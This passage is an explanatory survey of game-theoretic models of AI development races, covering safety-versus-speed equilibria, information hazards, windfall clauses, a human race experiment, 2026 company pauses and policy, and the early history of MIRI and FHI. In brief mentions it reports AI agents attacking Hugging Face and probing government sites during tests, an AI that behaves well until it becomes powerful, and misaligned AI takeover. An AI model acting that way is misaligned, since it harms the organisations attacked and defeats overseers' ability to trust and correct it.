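The second team can accept defeat, which is worth S(1 − e) to it on average, or cut its precautions slightly and win, which is worth just under t. It stops competing when these are equal, so t = S(1 − e). Putting this into the leader's equation gives S = Δ + S(1 − e), and therefore

S = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. For example, if the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the second team 0.2. The second team expects 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it loses. If it cut its precautions a little to win, its AI would work slightly less than 20 per cent of the time, so it would gain nothing.

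This argument has a gap, because a team that expects to lose has no particular reason to plan for a safety level of 0.2. It might plan for 0.1, and the leader would then have to drop to 0.3 to stay ahead. This is also a Nash equilibrium and is more dangerous, but the report does not discuss it.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) gave a reason for choosing the safer equilibrium. They added luck to a two-team version of the model, so that the team with the lower score sometimes wins. Both teams' plans then matter, because either team might win and have to carry out its plan. They found only one equilibrium, in which the leader's safety level approached Δ/e as the role of luck shrank towards zero.

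### The risk of disaster

The risk of disaster is the average of 1 − s for the winning team, taken over all the capabilities the teams might have. With no information, this average is easy to calculate because every team has the same safety level. With private information, it depends on how capable the best team is likely to be. With public information, it depends on how far ahead the best team is likely to be, and the average lead is µ/(n + 1).

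If K stands for en − e + 1, the formulas are:

- No information: the risk is 1 − µ/(en) if µ is less than en, and 0 otherwise.
- Private information: the risk is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)K) if µ is less than K, and K^n/((n + 1)µ^n) otherwise.
- Public information: the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is less than e. Otherwise it is that amount plus (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n).

If there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2, then en is 2. This is no more than µ, so with no information both teams take full precautions and the risk is zero. With private information, K is also 2, and the risk is 4/(3 × 4), or one third. With public information, the risk is 1 − 2/3 + 1/(3 × 4), which is 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

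Armstrong and colleagues presented their results as curves. Their formulas give these values:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

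Nobody has measured µ or e for real AI developers, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The important result is how the risk changes across the rows and columns.

### Why ignorance is safest

In every row, the risk is lowest when the teams have no information. The report calls this surprising, since people usually expect better information to lead to better decisions. Information does help each team decide what is best for itself, but in this model that often means taking a risk that endangers everyone else.

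In the third row, there are two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2. If neither team knows anything about capabilities, both take full precautions, because a small cut is unlikely to change the result. If they learn that one is ahead by only 0.1, the leader's safety level falls from 1 to 0.1, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 90 per cent. If they instead learn that the lead is more than 1, the leader keeps all its precautions. Because the risk is zero when the teams know nothing, information about capabilities can raise it but not lower it.

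With private information, a team that discovers it is weak has little to lose by gambling. Stronger teams know that weak rivals may gamble, so they cannot be as careful as they would like. In the first row, every team chooses a safety level of 0.5 when it knows nothing, but only the strongest possible team is that careful when teams have private information.

Bostrom calls this kind of problem an information hazard, a risk of harm from the spread of true information. In the model, the harm comes from information about who is ahead, so the result does not imply that all knowledge about AI is dangerous. The teams always know exactly how their precautions affect the risk of disaster, and the model leaves out research into how to make AI safe.

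### When private and public information change places

Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability (private information) or every team's (public information) depends on enmity and µ. In the third row, the risk of disaster is 33 per cent with private information and 42 per cent with public information. In the fourth row, public information is safer, with a risk of 42 per cent compared with 56 per cent for private information.

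When µ is high, the risk is lower if capabilities are private than if they are public. If teams know only their own capability, the winner takes a big risk only when it is weak, and since the most capable team wins, this happens only when every team is weak. If capabilities are public, the winner takes a big risk whenever one rival is close behind, which happens much more often. With two teams and e = 1, doubling µ from 2 to 4 reduces the risk from 33 to 8 per cent with private information, but only from 42 to 23 per cent with public information. With five teams, once µ is high enough, each doubling divides the risk by 32 if capabilities are private and by roughly 2 if they are public.

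When enmity is low, public information is safer than private information. With two teams and µ = 1, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.1 cuts the risk from 67 to 10 per cent if capabilities are public, but only to 39 per cent if they are private. When teams can see that a rival is ahead and do not much mind if it wins, they let it win safely.

Teams that know only their own capability find this harder. At low enmity, capable teams use nearly all their advantage for safety, so all the scores end up close together. A team that took slightly more care would fall behind many possible rivals. It would not mind each defeat very much, but it would lose so many more races that the extra care would still leave it worse off.

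With two teams and enmity of 0.5, public information is safer than private information until µ reaches about 1.7, and less safe above that. This result depends on the choice of equilibrium in the public case. If the second team planned to take no precautions, the risk in the fourth row would be 67 per cent instead of 42, and private information would be safer there too. The result is less secure than the finding that ignorance is safest, which holds for either equilibrium.

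### When more teams reduce the risk

Adding teams increases the risk if the teams have no information or if capabilities are public, except where the risk is already zero. With private information, adding teams can reduce the risk. In the last two rows of the table, going from two teams to five reduces it from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

Each team is less careful in a race of five than in a race of two. It takes full precautions only if its capability is at least 3, compared with 1.5 when there are two teams. But the winner is the best of the five, so it is seldom very weak. The winner takes some risk in 24 per cent of races with five teams and 14 per cent of races with two. When it does, the average chance of disaster is 17 per cent with five teams and 33 per cent with two. Multiplying the two figures for each race gives the risks in the table.

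At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only when µ is above about 3.8, where the risk is small anyway. At µ = 1, with capabilities still private, the risk is 72 per cent with five teams and 56 per cent with two. If the teams know one another's capabilities, five teams are no longer safer even at high µ. At µ = 4, going from two teams to five then raises the risk from 12 to 27 per cent.

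### What the authors recommended

Armstrong and colleagues considered what people could do about each of the quantities in the model.

They thought people could do little to change µ, because it depends mostly on the technology. Their best suggestion was to steer research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. This resembles Bostrom's earlier proposal to influence the order in which technologies arrive, applied to different ways of building AI. If skipping tests speeds up one method but not another, funders should favour the second, even if it is somewhat slower.

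Enmity seemed easier to change. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggested reducing it by building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, forming joint projects and agreeing on common aims. They wrote that "friendly teams make friendly AIs". Which of these would work depends on why a team minds losing. If it fears what a rival would do with the AI, a credible promise to use it for everyone's benefit might help. If it fears losing money, the rival would have to share the profits.

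Better relations might also allow teams to agree on more precautions than they would choose separately. In the race between two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, an agreement to take full precautions would double each team's expected payoff. But each team would still gain by secretly cheating, so the agreement would need verification, which Shulman and Armstrong had expected to be very difficult.

The report recommends encouraging groups to merge, which would reduce the number of teams. With e = 1 and µ = 1, going from five teams to two lowers the risk from 80 to 50 per cent when nobody has any information, and from 83 to 67 per cent in the other two cases. If all the teams merged into one, it would have no rival and so no reason to take any risk. The model treats a merged team like any other, though a real one might be more capable than either of the teams that formed it. If that gave it a longer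 lead that everyone could see, it could take even more precautions.

According to the report, splitting teams up to take advantage of the exception for private information would be useful only in very specific situations, and the new teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities. The last two rows of the table show that having five teams instead of two lowers the risk by less than one percentage point if they keep their capabilities secret, and raises it by about fifteen if they do not.

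Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman advised teams to share more about their capabilities when µ and enmity are both low, and to keep their private knowledge to themselves when either is high. They expected to have only limited influence over this, and warned in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach.

That footnote matters because secrecy and enmity affect each other. Suppose two hostile teams have e = 1 and µ = 2. If they keep their capabilities private, the risk is 33 per cent. If they reveal them and stay as hostile, it rises to 42 per cent. But if openness builds enough trust to halve their enmity, the risk falls to 23 per cent. In this example, openness reduces the risk if it brings enmity below about 0.76. The model treats enmity as fixed, so it cannot predict whether openness would do this.

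The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *AI race* adds that the model itself could be an information hazard. If developers learn that ignorance is safest, they may adopt a culture of secrecy that makes it harder for rivals to trust one another. The entry also mentions a concern like Hanson's, that public talk of a winner-take-all race may discourage cooperation.

### What the model assumes

The report says that the model leaves out many complications but is enough to provide useful insights. The abstract of the journal version is more careful. There Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the precipice*, added that the results point to ways of making AI development safer if they "persist in more realistic models and analysis". The main simplifications are these:

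- **One round.** Each team chooses its safety level once and keeps to it until somebody wins. A real developer could slow down if its system began to look dangerous, or speed up if a rival announced a breakthrough. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, two firms can change their speed at any time.
- **One certain winner.** The team with the highest score always wins, and the race then ends. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because research involves luck. It makes tiny differences in safety decisive when two teams are close. It also means that once one team has built a safe AI, no other team can build a dangerous one, which resembles the first-mover effect that Yudkowsky expected.
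- **Equal enmity.** Every team minds every other team's success to the same degree. In reality, two companies in the same country might mind each other's success much less than they would mind a foreign government's.
- **Known odds.** All the teams agree that the chance of disaster is exactly 1 − s. Shulman and Armstrong had earlier expected the developer that most underestimated the danger to take the lead. That cannot happen in this model, where teams take risks knowingly. If real teams are overconfident, the race could be more dangerous than the formulas imply.
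- **Disaster caused only by the winner.** A losing team can be as reckless as it likes without hurting anyone. If a careless team causes a disaster before its rivals finish, the model counts it as the winner. Real developers could also cause serious harm with weaker systems along the way.

The model also assumes that safety always slows development. Brundage questioned this in his comments for *Superintelligence 28*. He suggested that customers might reward ethical companies, and that AI designed to work closely with people over long periods might need to be safe to be useful. A company would then have selfish reasons to invest in safety even during a race. He thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well, and valued it mainly as a way to examine assumptions and inspire richer models.

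His objection is strongest for faults that users notice, such as an assistant that deletes their files. It is weaker for the danger that most worried Bostrom and Yudkowsky, a machine that behaves well until it becomes powerful. Customers cannot reward a company for preventing a fault they have never seen, so precautions against this danger could still slow a company down without winning any business.

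## Tests of the race argument

The 2013 model assumes that each team makes one choice, that the highest score always wins, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Researchers have since changed these assumptions one at a time, and some of the model's conclusions hold up much better than others.

### When luck helps decide the winner

In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the team with the lower score sometimes wins. A team whose score is d points ahead wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is what they call the decisiveness of the race. At m = 2, a team with a lead of 0.1 wins 55 per cent of races, and at m = 20 it wins 88 per cent. The 2013 model is the case in which m is infinite.

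Luck gives teams less reason to cut precautions, because a small cut improves their chances less. Suppose two states know that they are equally capable, and each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the 2013 model, both drop all precautions. When luck is added, each chooses a safety level of 2/m, up to a maximum of 1. They take full precautions at m = 2, but their safety level falls to 0.5 at m = 4 and to 0.1 at m = 20.

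Whether secrecy is safer also depends on luck. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut precautions to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that making capabilities public is riskier than keeping them private only in highly decisive races, where luck matters little. They give the atomic bomb as an example of a race that better information might have prevented. Albert Einstein had urged the American government to work on the bomb, but later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb".

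They expect a race to be decisive when the new technology is an improved version of an existing one, and less decisive when researchers have to search widely for something that works. AI developers have mostly enlarged and refined known methods, so openness about AI capabilities may well be dangerous.

Two more of the 2013 conclusions change once losing teams matter. If the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster, the race becomes more dangerous, because each state bears the full burden of its own precautions and can rely partly on its rival's. In the 2013 model with public capabilities, a longer lead never makes the winner less careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states deciding when to use a risky technology, found that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard holds back unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the same line of work found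 that a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high, since a bitter rival that is far behind has little to lose.

### Many rounds, and companies that copy success

Real companies make many decisions during a race and watch their competitors. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this with companies that imitate whoever earns more. In each round, a company either plays safe, which costs 1 and moves it one step, or plays unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it s steps. Competitors share a small market in every round, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize. A company that always plays unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings.

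In a short race, the prize matters far more than the market. Suppose unsafe companies move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Two rivals share the prize after 100 rounds if both play safe and after 67 if both play unsafe, but each unsafe company loses everything with probability p. Unsafe play therefore earns 1.5 × (1 − p) times as much per round as safe play, so the companies as a group do better playing safe when p is above one third.

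The threshold is different when companies imitate one another. An unsafe company that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe play spreads whenever p is below 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78 per cent.

| Setback risk (short race, s = 1.5) | Best for the companies as a group | What spreads | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helpful |
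| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Little or none |

In a very long race, companies can play safe even when they would all earn more by taking risks. The distant prize hardly matters, so a company depends on what it sells in each round. Suppose the setback risk is 20 per cent, and customers discover unsafe work half the time and then refuse to buy. With the paper's market size and costs, two safe companies earn about 1.0 each per round and two unsafe ones about 1.2. Yet each company does better playing safe whatever its rival does, because a safe company gets the whole market when customers refuse to buy from its rival. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

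That conclusion depends on whose losses count. The paper measures social welfare by the average earnings of the companies in the race. Its results still hold when one company's setback hurts the others, but a disaster that kills customers would need a different calculation. A 30 per cent chance of human extinction, for example, would not be a reason to leave developers alone. The model is much more useful for ordinary failures, such as a faulty product that ruins its maker, and for showing that the right rule depends on how close the prize is.

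Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated races in which some companies have many more connections than others. Unsafe play became much rarer in these networks, but arranging equally connected companies on a grid made almost no difference. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a few well-connected firms. However, their simulations had between 100 and 1,024 players, whereas only a few companies build the most advanced AI.

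### Sharing the prize

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman recommended reducing enmity. Developers could do this with a windfall clause, a promise to give away a large share of any enormous profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added this promise to the 2013 model.

Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let d measure how little the companies value the causes that receive it, from 0 (as much as their own profits) to 1 (not at all). The promise multiplies enmity by

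(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

Suppose one of two companies is 0.3 ahead, both know it, and enmity is 1. Without a clause, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. If both promise to give away half the prize and d is 0.2, enmity falls to 0.56 and the leader's safety level rises to 0.54. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.49, even though it keeps only half the profits, because its AI is much more likely to work. The other company's expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.22. If both promised to give away about three quarters of the prize, the leader would take full precautions.

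The promise has no effect if the companies don't value the donations, since d is then 1 and enmity stays the same. A company so far ahead that it already takes full precautions would lose by signing, and in the example its payoff would fall from 1 to 0.9. But Bova and colleagues found that companies would seldom want to withdraw after learning one another's capabilities, and that they gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous.

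They suggest a contract that takes effect only once every competitor has joined, so that companies don't wait for others to sign first. Enforcing it is harder, because a company with the most powerful AI in the world might be able to obstruct any court that tried to collect. Rivals need to trust the company's promise, and this gives them good reason to doubt it.

### When everyone suffers the disaster

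Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the severity of a possible disaster may not affect when developers launch an AI, even though it seems that a worse disaster should make them more careful. Suppose a launch has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which each of two rivals loses 1,000. If the launch works, the first to launch gains 100 and the other gets nothing.

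- Launching first is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10.
- Letting the rival launch first is worth −0.1 × 1,000 = −100.

Launching first is better by 90. If the loss from the disaster is 10,000 instead, the values are −910 and −1,000, and the difference is still 90 because both values include the same loss. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational players launch despite an expected loss. A bigger disaster enlarges this region, because more launches have a negative value while the advantage of being first stays the same. He therefore expects the race to continue even after a serious accident short of extinction.

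The size of the disaster cancels out only if each player assumes that its rival will launch anyway. If both wait in this example, both get zero, which is better than −10. A player who trusts its rival to wait will wait too, and the size of the disaster then matters a great deal. Tan cites a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that restraint can be stable when the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that they describe the situation before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way.

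The result also holds only if the danger is the same whoever launches. If joining the race makes both sides hurry and raises the chance of disaster from 10 to 20 per cent, launching first is worth 80 − 200 = −120, which is worse than letting a slower rival go first. A serious accident could still slow the race if it changed what each side expects the other to do.

Tan proposes sharing the prize and making developers liable for the harm they cause. Nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, but Tan argues that the threat of paying for a smaller disaster could still deter developers from risking one, because they cannot know beforehand whether a failure will be survivable. This works only if developers think they would have a fairly good chance of surviving to pay.

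*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) compares racing with a moratorium when luck affects who wins. It sets safety at 1 for a moratorium and 0.85 for racing. A player that loses without a disaster still receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, much like enmity in the 2013 model. Suppose two equal rivals each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, but one could raise its chance to 70 per cent by racing alone. If W is 0.5, keeping the moratorium is worth 0.75 to that player and breaking it 0.745. If W is 1, keeping it is worth 0.5 and breaking it about 0.6. A moratorium can therefore serve both sides' interests, but only if the loser still receives enough.

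Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached a result close to Tan's using a different model, in which companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the market is large enough, the companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the same resources among more companies shifts effort towards speed and increases the risk, which supports the 2013 report's advice to encourage mergers.

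### When companies can slow down

In most of the models so far, companies cannot watch a rival and slow down when the rival does. Han and colleagues included companies that play safe at first and then copy their rival's last move, but these can choose only between two fixed speeds. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can change speed whenever they like. In this model, safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than AI can. Disaster becomes possible only when the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

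Suppose developing at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year, but safety research moves at half that speed. If both firms keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by 5 per cent a year without risk. If both race, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year, but each year brings some chance of disaster. When that chance is constant and below 5 per cent, both firms earn more by racing than if both slow down. At 4 per cent a year, the chance of disaster over ten years is about one in three, which the firms accept because they count only their own lost profits.

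At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint can be equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects. At high levels, only restraint remains an equilibrium. Unlike the firms in Tan's model, these firms react to a greater risk of disaster as most people would expect, because each can see that a rival has paused. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) likewise found that when the risk is high, firms would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot reliably observe whether their rivals have stopped, they enter a war of attrition, with each waiting for the other to give in.

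In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leading firm pauses, while the firm behind keeps racing until it catches up. This does no harm in the model because the danger comes from the most advanced system. It would be more harmful if the follower were careless with weaker systems.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide new systems until it releases them, it can build a lead before its rival responds, and the longer that delay, the more tempting it is to cheat. This is a practical problem, since Anthropic's most advanced models were still unreleased when METR assessed the company's speed-up. Keeping capabilities private, as advised in 2013, may prevent a panic between close rivals, but it also prevents them from checking that they have both slowed down.

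### An experiment with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race. The main analysis included 338 of the 471 people recruited online. Paired players represented rival companies. In each round, both chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a one in five chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2.

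The winner could then suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the game. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always chose safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe would each expect 61 points in the 10 per cent group, 27 in the 60 per cent group and 7 in the 90 per cent group.

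Players nevertheless chose the unsafe option in 64, 56 and 56 per cent of cases respectively. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that the 90 per cent group would be more careful than the 60 per cent group, but the two barely differed (a standardised effect of 0.03, where 0.2 usually counts as small). A player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, did not predict unsafe play, though the researchers had expected it to. Only the 10 per cent group, which they added later, behaved somewhat differently, with a standardised effect of about 0.3.

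The clearest other pattern was that players responded to their rivals. The odds that a player would choose unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so. Someone who would otherwise choose unsafe half the time would then do it about 65 per cent of the time.

Players who were behind also chose unsafe more often, as the title states, but this finding is fragile. When both players had chosen safe in the previous round, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would move a player from a 50 to a 57 per cent chance of choosing unsafe. The result is barely statistically significant when the analysis includes each player's first choice (p = 0.048), and not significant without it (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

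The rules of the game may also have produced some of this pattern. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player well behind risked almost nothing by choosing unsafe, while the leader had something to lose. The trailing player resembles the weak team in the 2013 model, which takes risks because it seldom wins. But this behavior does not show that fear of falling behind makes people reckless when recklessness would hurt them too.

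A bigger limitation is that every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition itself contributed to unsafe choices. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the race argument concerns a disaster that hurts everyone. The players also had only a few pounds at stake and, unlike AI developers, had no lawyers, safety teams or months to think. The experiment does make it plausible that one side's carelessness encourages the other's, because even strangers with little at stake reacted this way. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a follow-up in which language models played the same game and adopted more extreme strategies than people did.

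### Is racing in the racer's own interest?

In all these models, a rational competitor's choice depends on the assumed payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that supporters of racing have the payoffs wrong.

The usual case for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it can dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who controls it, and that someone else is racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model this view as a game between two countries. If neither races, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

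They object that racing brings several largely separate dangers, even for the likely winner. A misaligned AI might take over, or a small group might misuse an AI that works. Rivals might start a war to prevent their own defeat. Rapid change might damage institutions until they collapse, and people might gradually hand control to machines that individually do as they are told. Rejecting one scenario does little to rule out the others. If the five were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23 per cent.

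Suppose these dangers reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, and of racing together from 2 to 1. A country should now hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, because holding back is then worth 3 and racing 2, but it should still race if it expects its rival to race, because racing is then worth 1 and holding back 0. Racing is the better choice only if the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to race. The decision therefore depends on trust, and each country can influence the other's expectations through inspections, agreements or threats.

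Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, much as Fearon doubted that a lead in AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, and their critics' best reply builds on this concession. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays on AI reportedly influenced American officials, calling the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". If he is right, a country that holds back gives up its chance of winning and still faces the danger, as Tan also argues.

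Another reply is that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and may need them as assistants, so slowing AI also slows safety research. This is a reason to build such systems at some point, but not to rush on to more advanced ones. Bostrom's plan to reach AGI quickly and then pause rests on the same premise, and it works only if the leading developer is far enough ahead to pause.

The reply about a determined opponent depends on whether the opponent is in fact determined. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States would be starting the race it fears losing. Two of them also wrote the earlier paper, so this is not an independent check.

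### Companies in 2026

Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026 in a way that resembles the 2013 model. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In the model, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity (s = Δ/e), so a developer with almost no lead takes almost no precautions.

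The case matches the model only in part. Anthropic gave up one precaution and kept others, while the model's formula covers everything a developer does for safety. But the company made its willingness to pause depend on its lead over other developers, which is the model's central mechanism.

OpenAI stopped some of its work despite having close competitors, which no one would expect from the formula. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It paused training again in September, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that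 it had also shelved a model planned for October.

These pauses followed failures that outsiders could see or that OpenAI found in its own tests. A company whose agents break into other organisations may lose customers and face lawsuits or new laws, so stopping can make commercial sense even during a race. That fits Brundage's objection that developers do not always lose their position by prioritising safety, though only for faults that are discovered. Two weeks is also a small part of even a three-month lead.

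In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of established companies.

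Amodei's call to slow AI development makes sense in Fudenberg and Koh's model at intermediate risk, where firms may race only because each expects the other to. Public support for a slowdown could change those expectations, but a company that planned to keep racing could easily express it too. Letting outsiders see unreleased systems would be stronger evidence of a company's intentions. Anthropic promised to admit embedded outside evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

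None of this measures how much competition reduces safety. That would require knowing what precautions Anthropic or OpenAI would have taken without rivals, which nobody can observe. Anthropic might have weakened its promise anyway because it found the old standard impractical, and OpenAI might have paused for longer if nobody else had been close. Records of how long each company tested its models before and after a competitor's release would be better evidence, though any difference could also reflect changes in the models.

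### Governments in 2026

American officials have mostly described AI as something to win. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's September 2026 statement, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his promise that the United States would stay ahead of China and everyone else. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, who wrote in August about the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

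The government did support some safety measures. At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies its own race model to the accord. The accord is voluntary and, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), leaves the companies to police themselves. Better internal controls could reduce accidents at each company, but each would still have a reason to finish before its rivals.

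Official statements about winning are weak evidence of how fast a government will push, because politicians also use them to please voters and investors. But foreign governments still have to decide how seriously to take them. If China's leaders would hold back only while they thought the United States probably would too, a president's public promise to win makes American restraint harder for them to believe in. Hanson warned in 2008 that a race can begin this way, whether or not the technology would let the winner take everything.

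## How the concern became an organised field

In 2000, people discussed the idea that AI might endanger humanity mainly on internet mailing lists. Company heads and governments now argue about it in public. The idea spread partly because a few of the people who held it found donors, set up institutes and attracted readers.

### Mailing lists, institutes and blogs

Two more mailing lists followed the Extropians list. Yudkowsky started one in March 1999 for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, and SL4, a list about superintelligence and existential risks, opened in February 2000. On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky posted a plan for reaching the Singularity to three lists. In July he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. At that point all three founders still wanted to hasten AI.

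The institute stayed very small for years. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it began designing a programming language for AI in 2001 and gave up in 2003. It appointed an executive director in 2004, and in 2005 it moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, closer to technology investors. That winter Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched donations up to $100,000. Five years later Jaan Tallinn, who had helped create Skype, and the donor Edwin Evans matched up to $125,000. Between these two campaigns, the institute discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803. In 2011 its offices were four apartments in Berkeley.

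In 2005, James Martin, an entrepreneur who wrote about the future, gave Oxford University more than £70 million, a small part of which paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first recruits, wrote a history of the institute after it closed, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He recalls that it began with only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. The Oxford school that managed Martin's money gave the institute £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or less than £200,000 a year.

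The shortage of money affected what the researchers studied. One of their main early projects, funded by the European Union, was about the ethics of improving human abilities with drugs and other technologies. Sandberg quotes someone, apparently from the institute, complaining that without unrestricted donations they had to chase academic grants and do work they considered less important. AI was among the risks that worried them most, but it became a main research topic only around 2010. Bostrom had started a book on existential risks in 2009, and its chapter on AI outgrew the rest. The institute hired Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety.

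Blogs brought in more people than the academic papers did. In November 2006 the Oxford institute helped start *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about errors in human thinking, where Hanson and Yudkowsky later held their debate. Yudkowsky had told the SL4 list in 2003 that he needed bright programmers and was planning a book on rationality to attract them. He wrote hundreds of blog posts on the subject instead, and in February 2009 he founded a new site, LessWrong. Many visiting fellows at Yudkowsky's own institute first heard of it through LessWrong. He also wrote a long Harry Potter fan fiction about scientific reasoning, and at least four of his institute's major donors in 2013 had discovered it through that story.

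From 2006 to 2012 the Singularity Institute also ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, which began at Stanford with money from Thiel. Speakers ranged from AI researchers to enthusiasts such as Kurzweil, so the audience heard much optimism along with the warnings. In December 2012 the institute sold the conference so that it could concentrate on research, and the following month it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

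### The AI researchers' panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term effects of their work. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including the two chairs but not Bostrom or Yudkowsky. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975.

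The chairs published an interim report that August. Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the members felt "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The members suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable.

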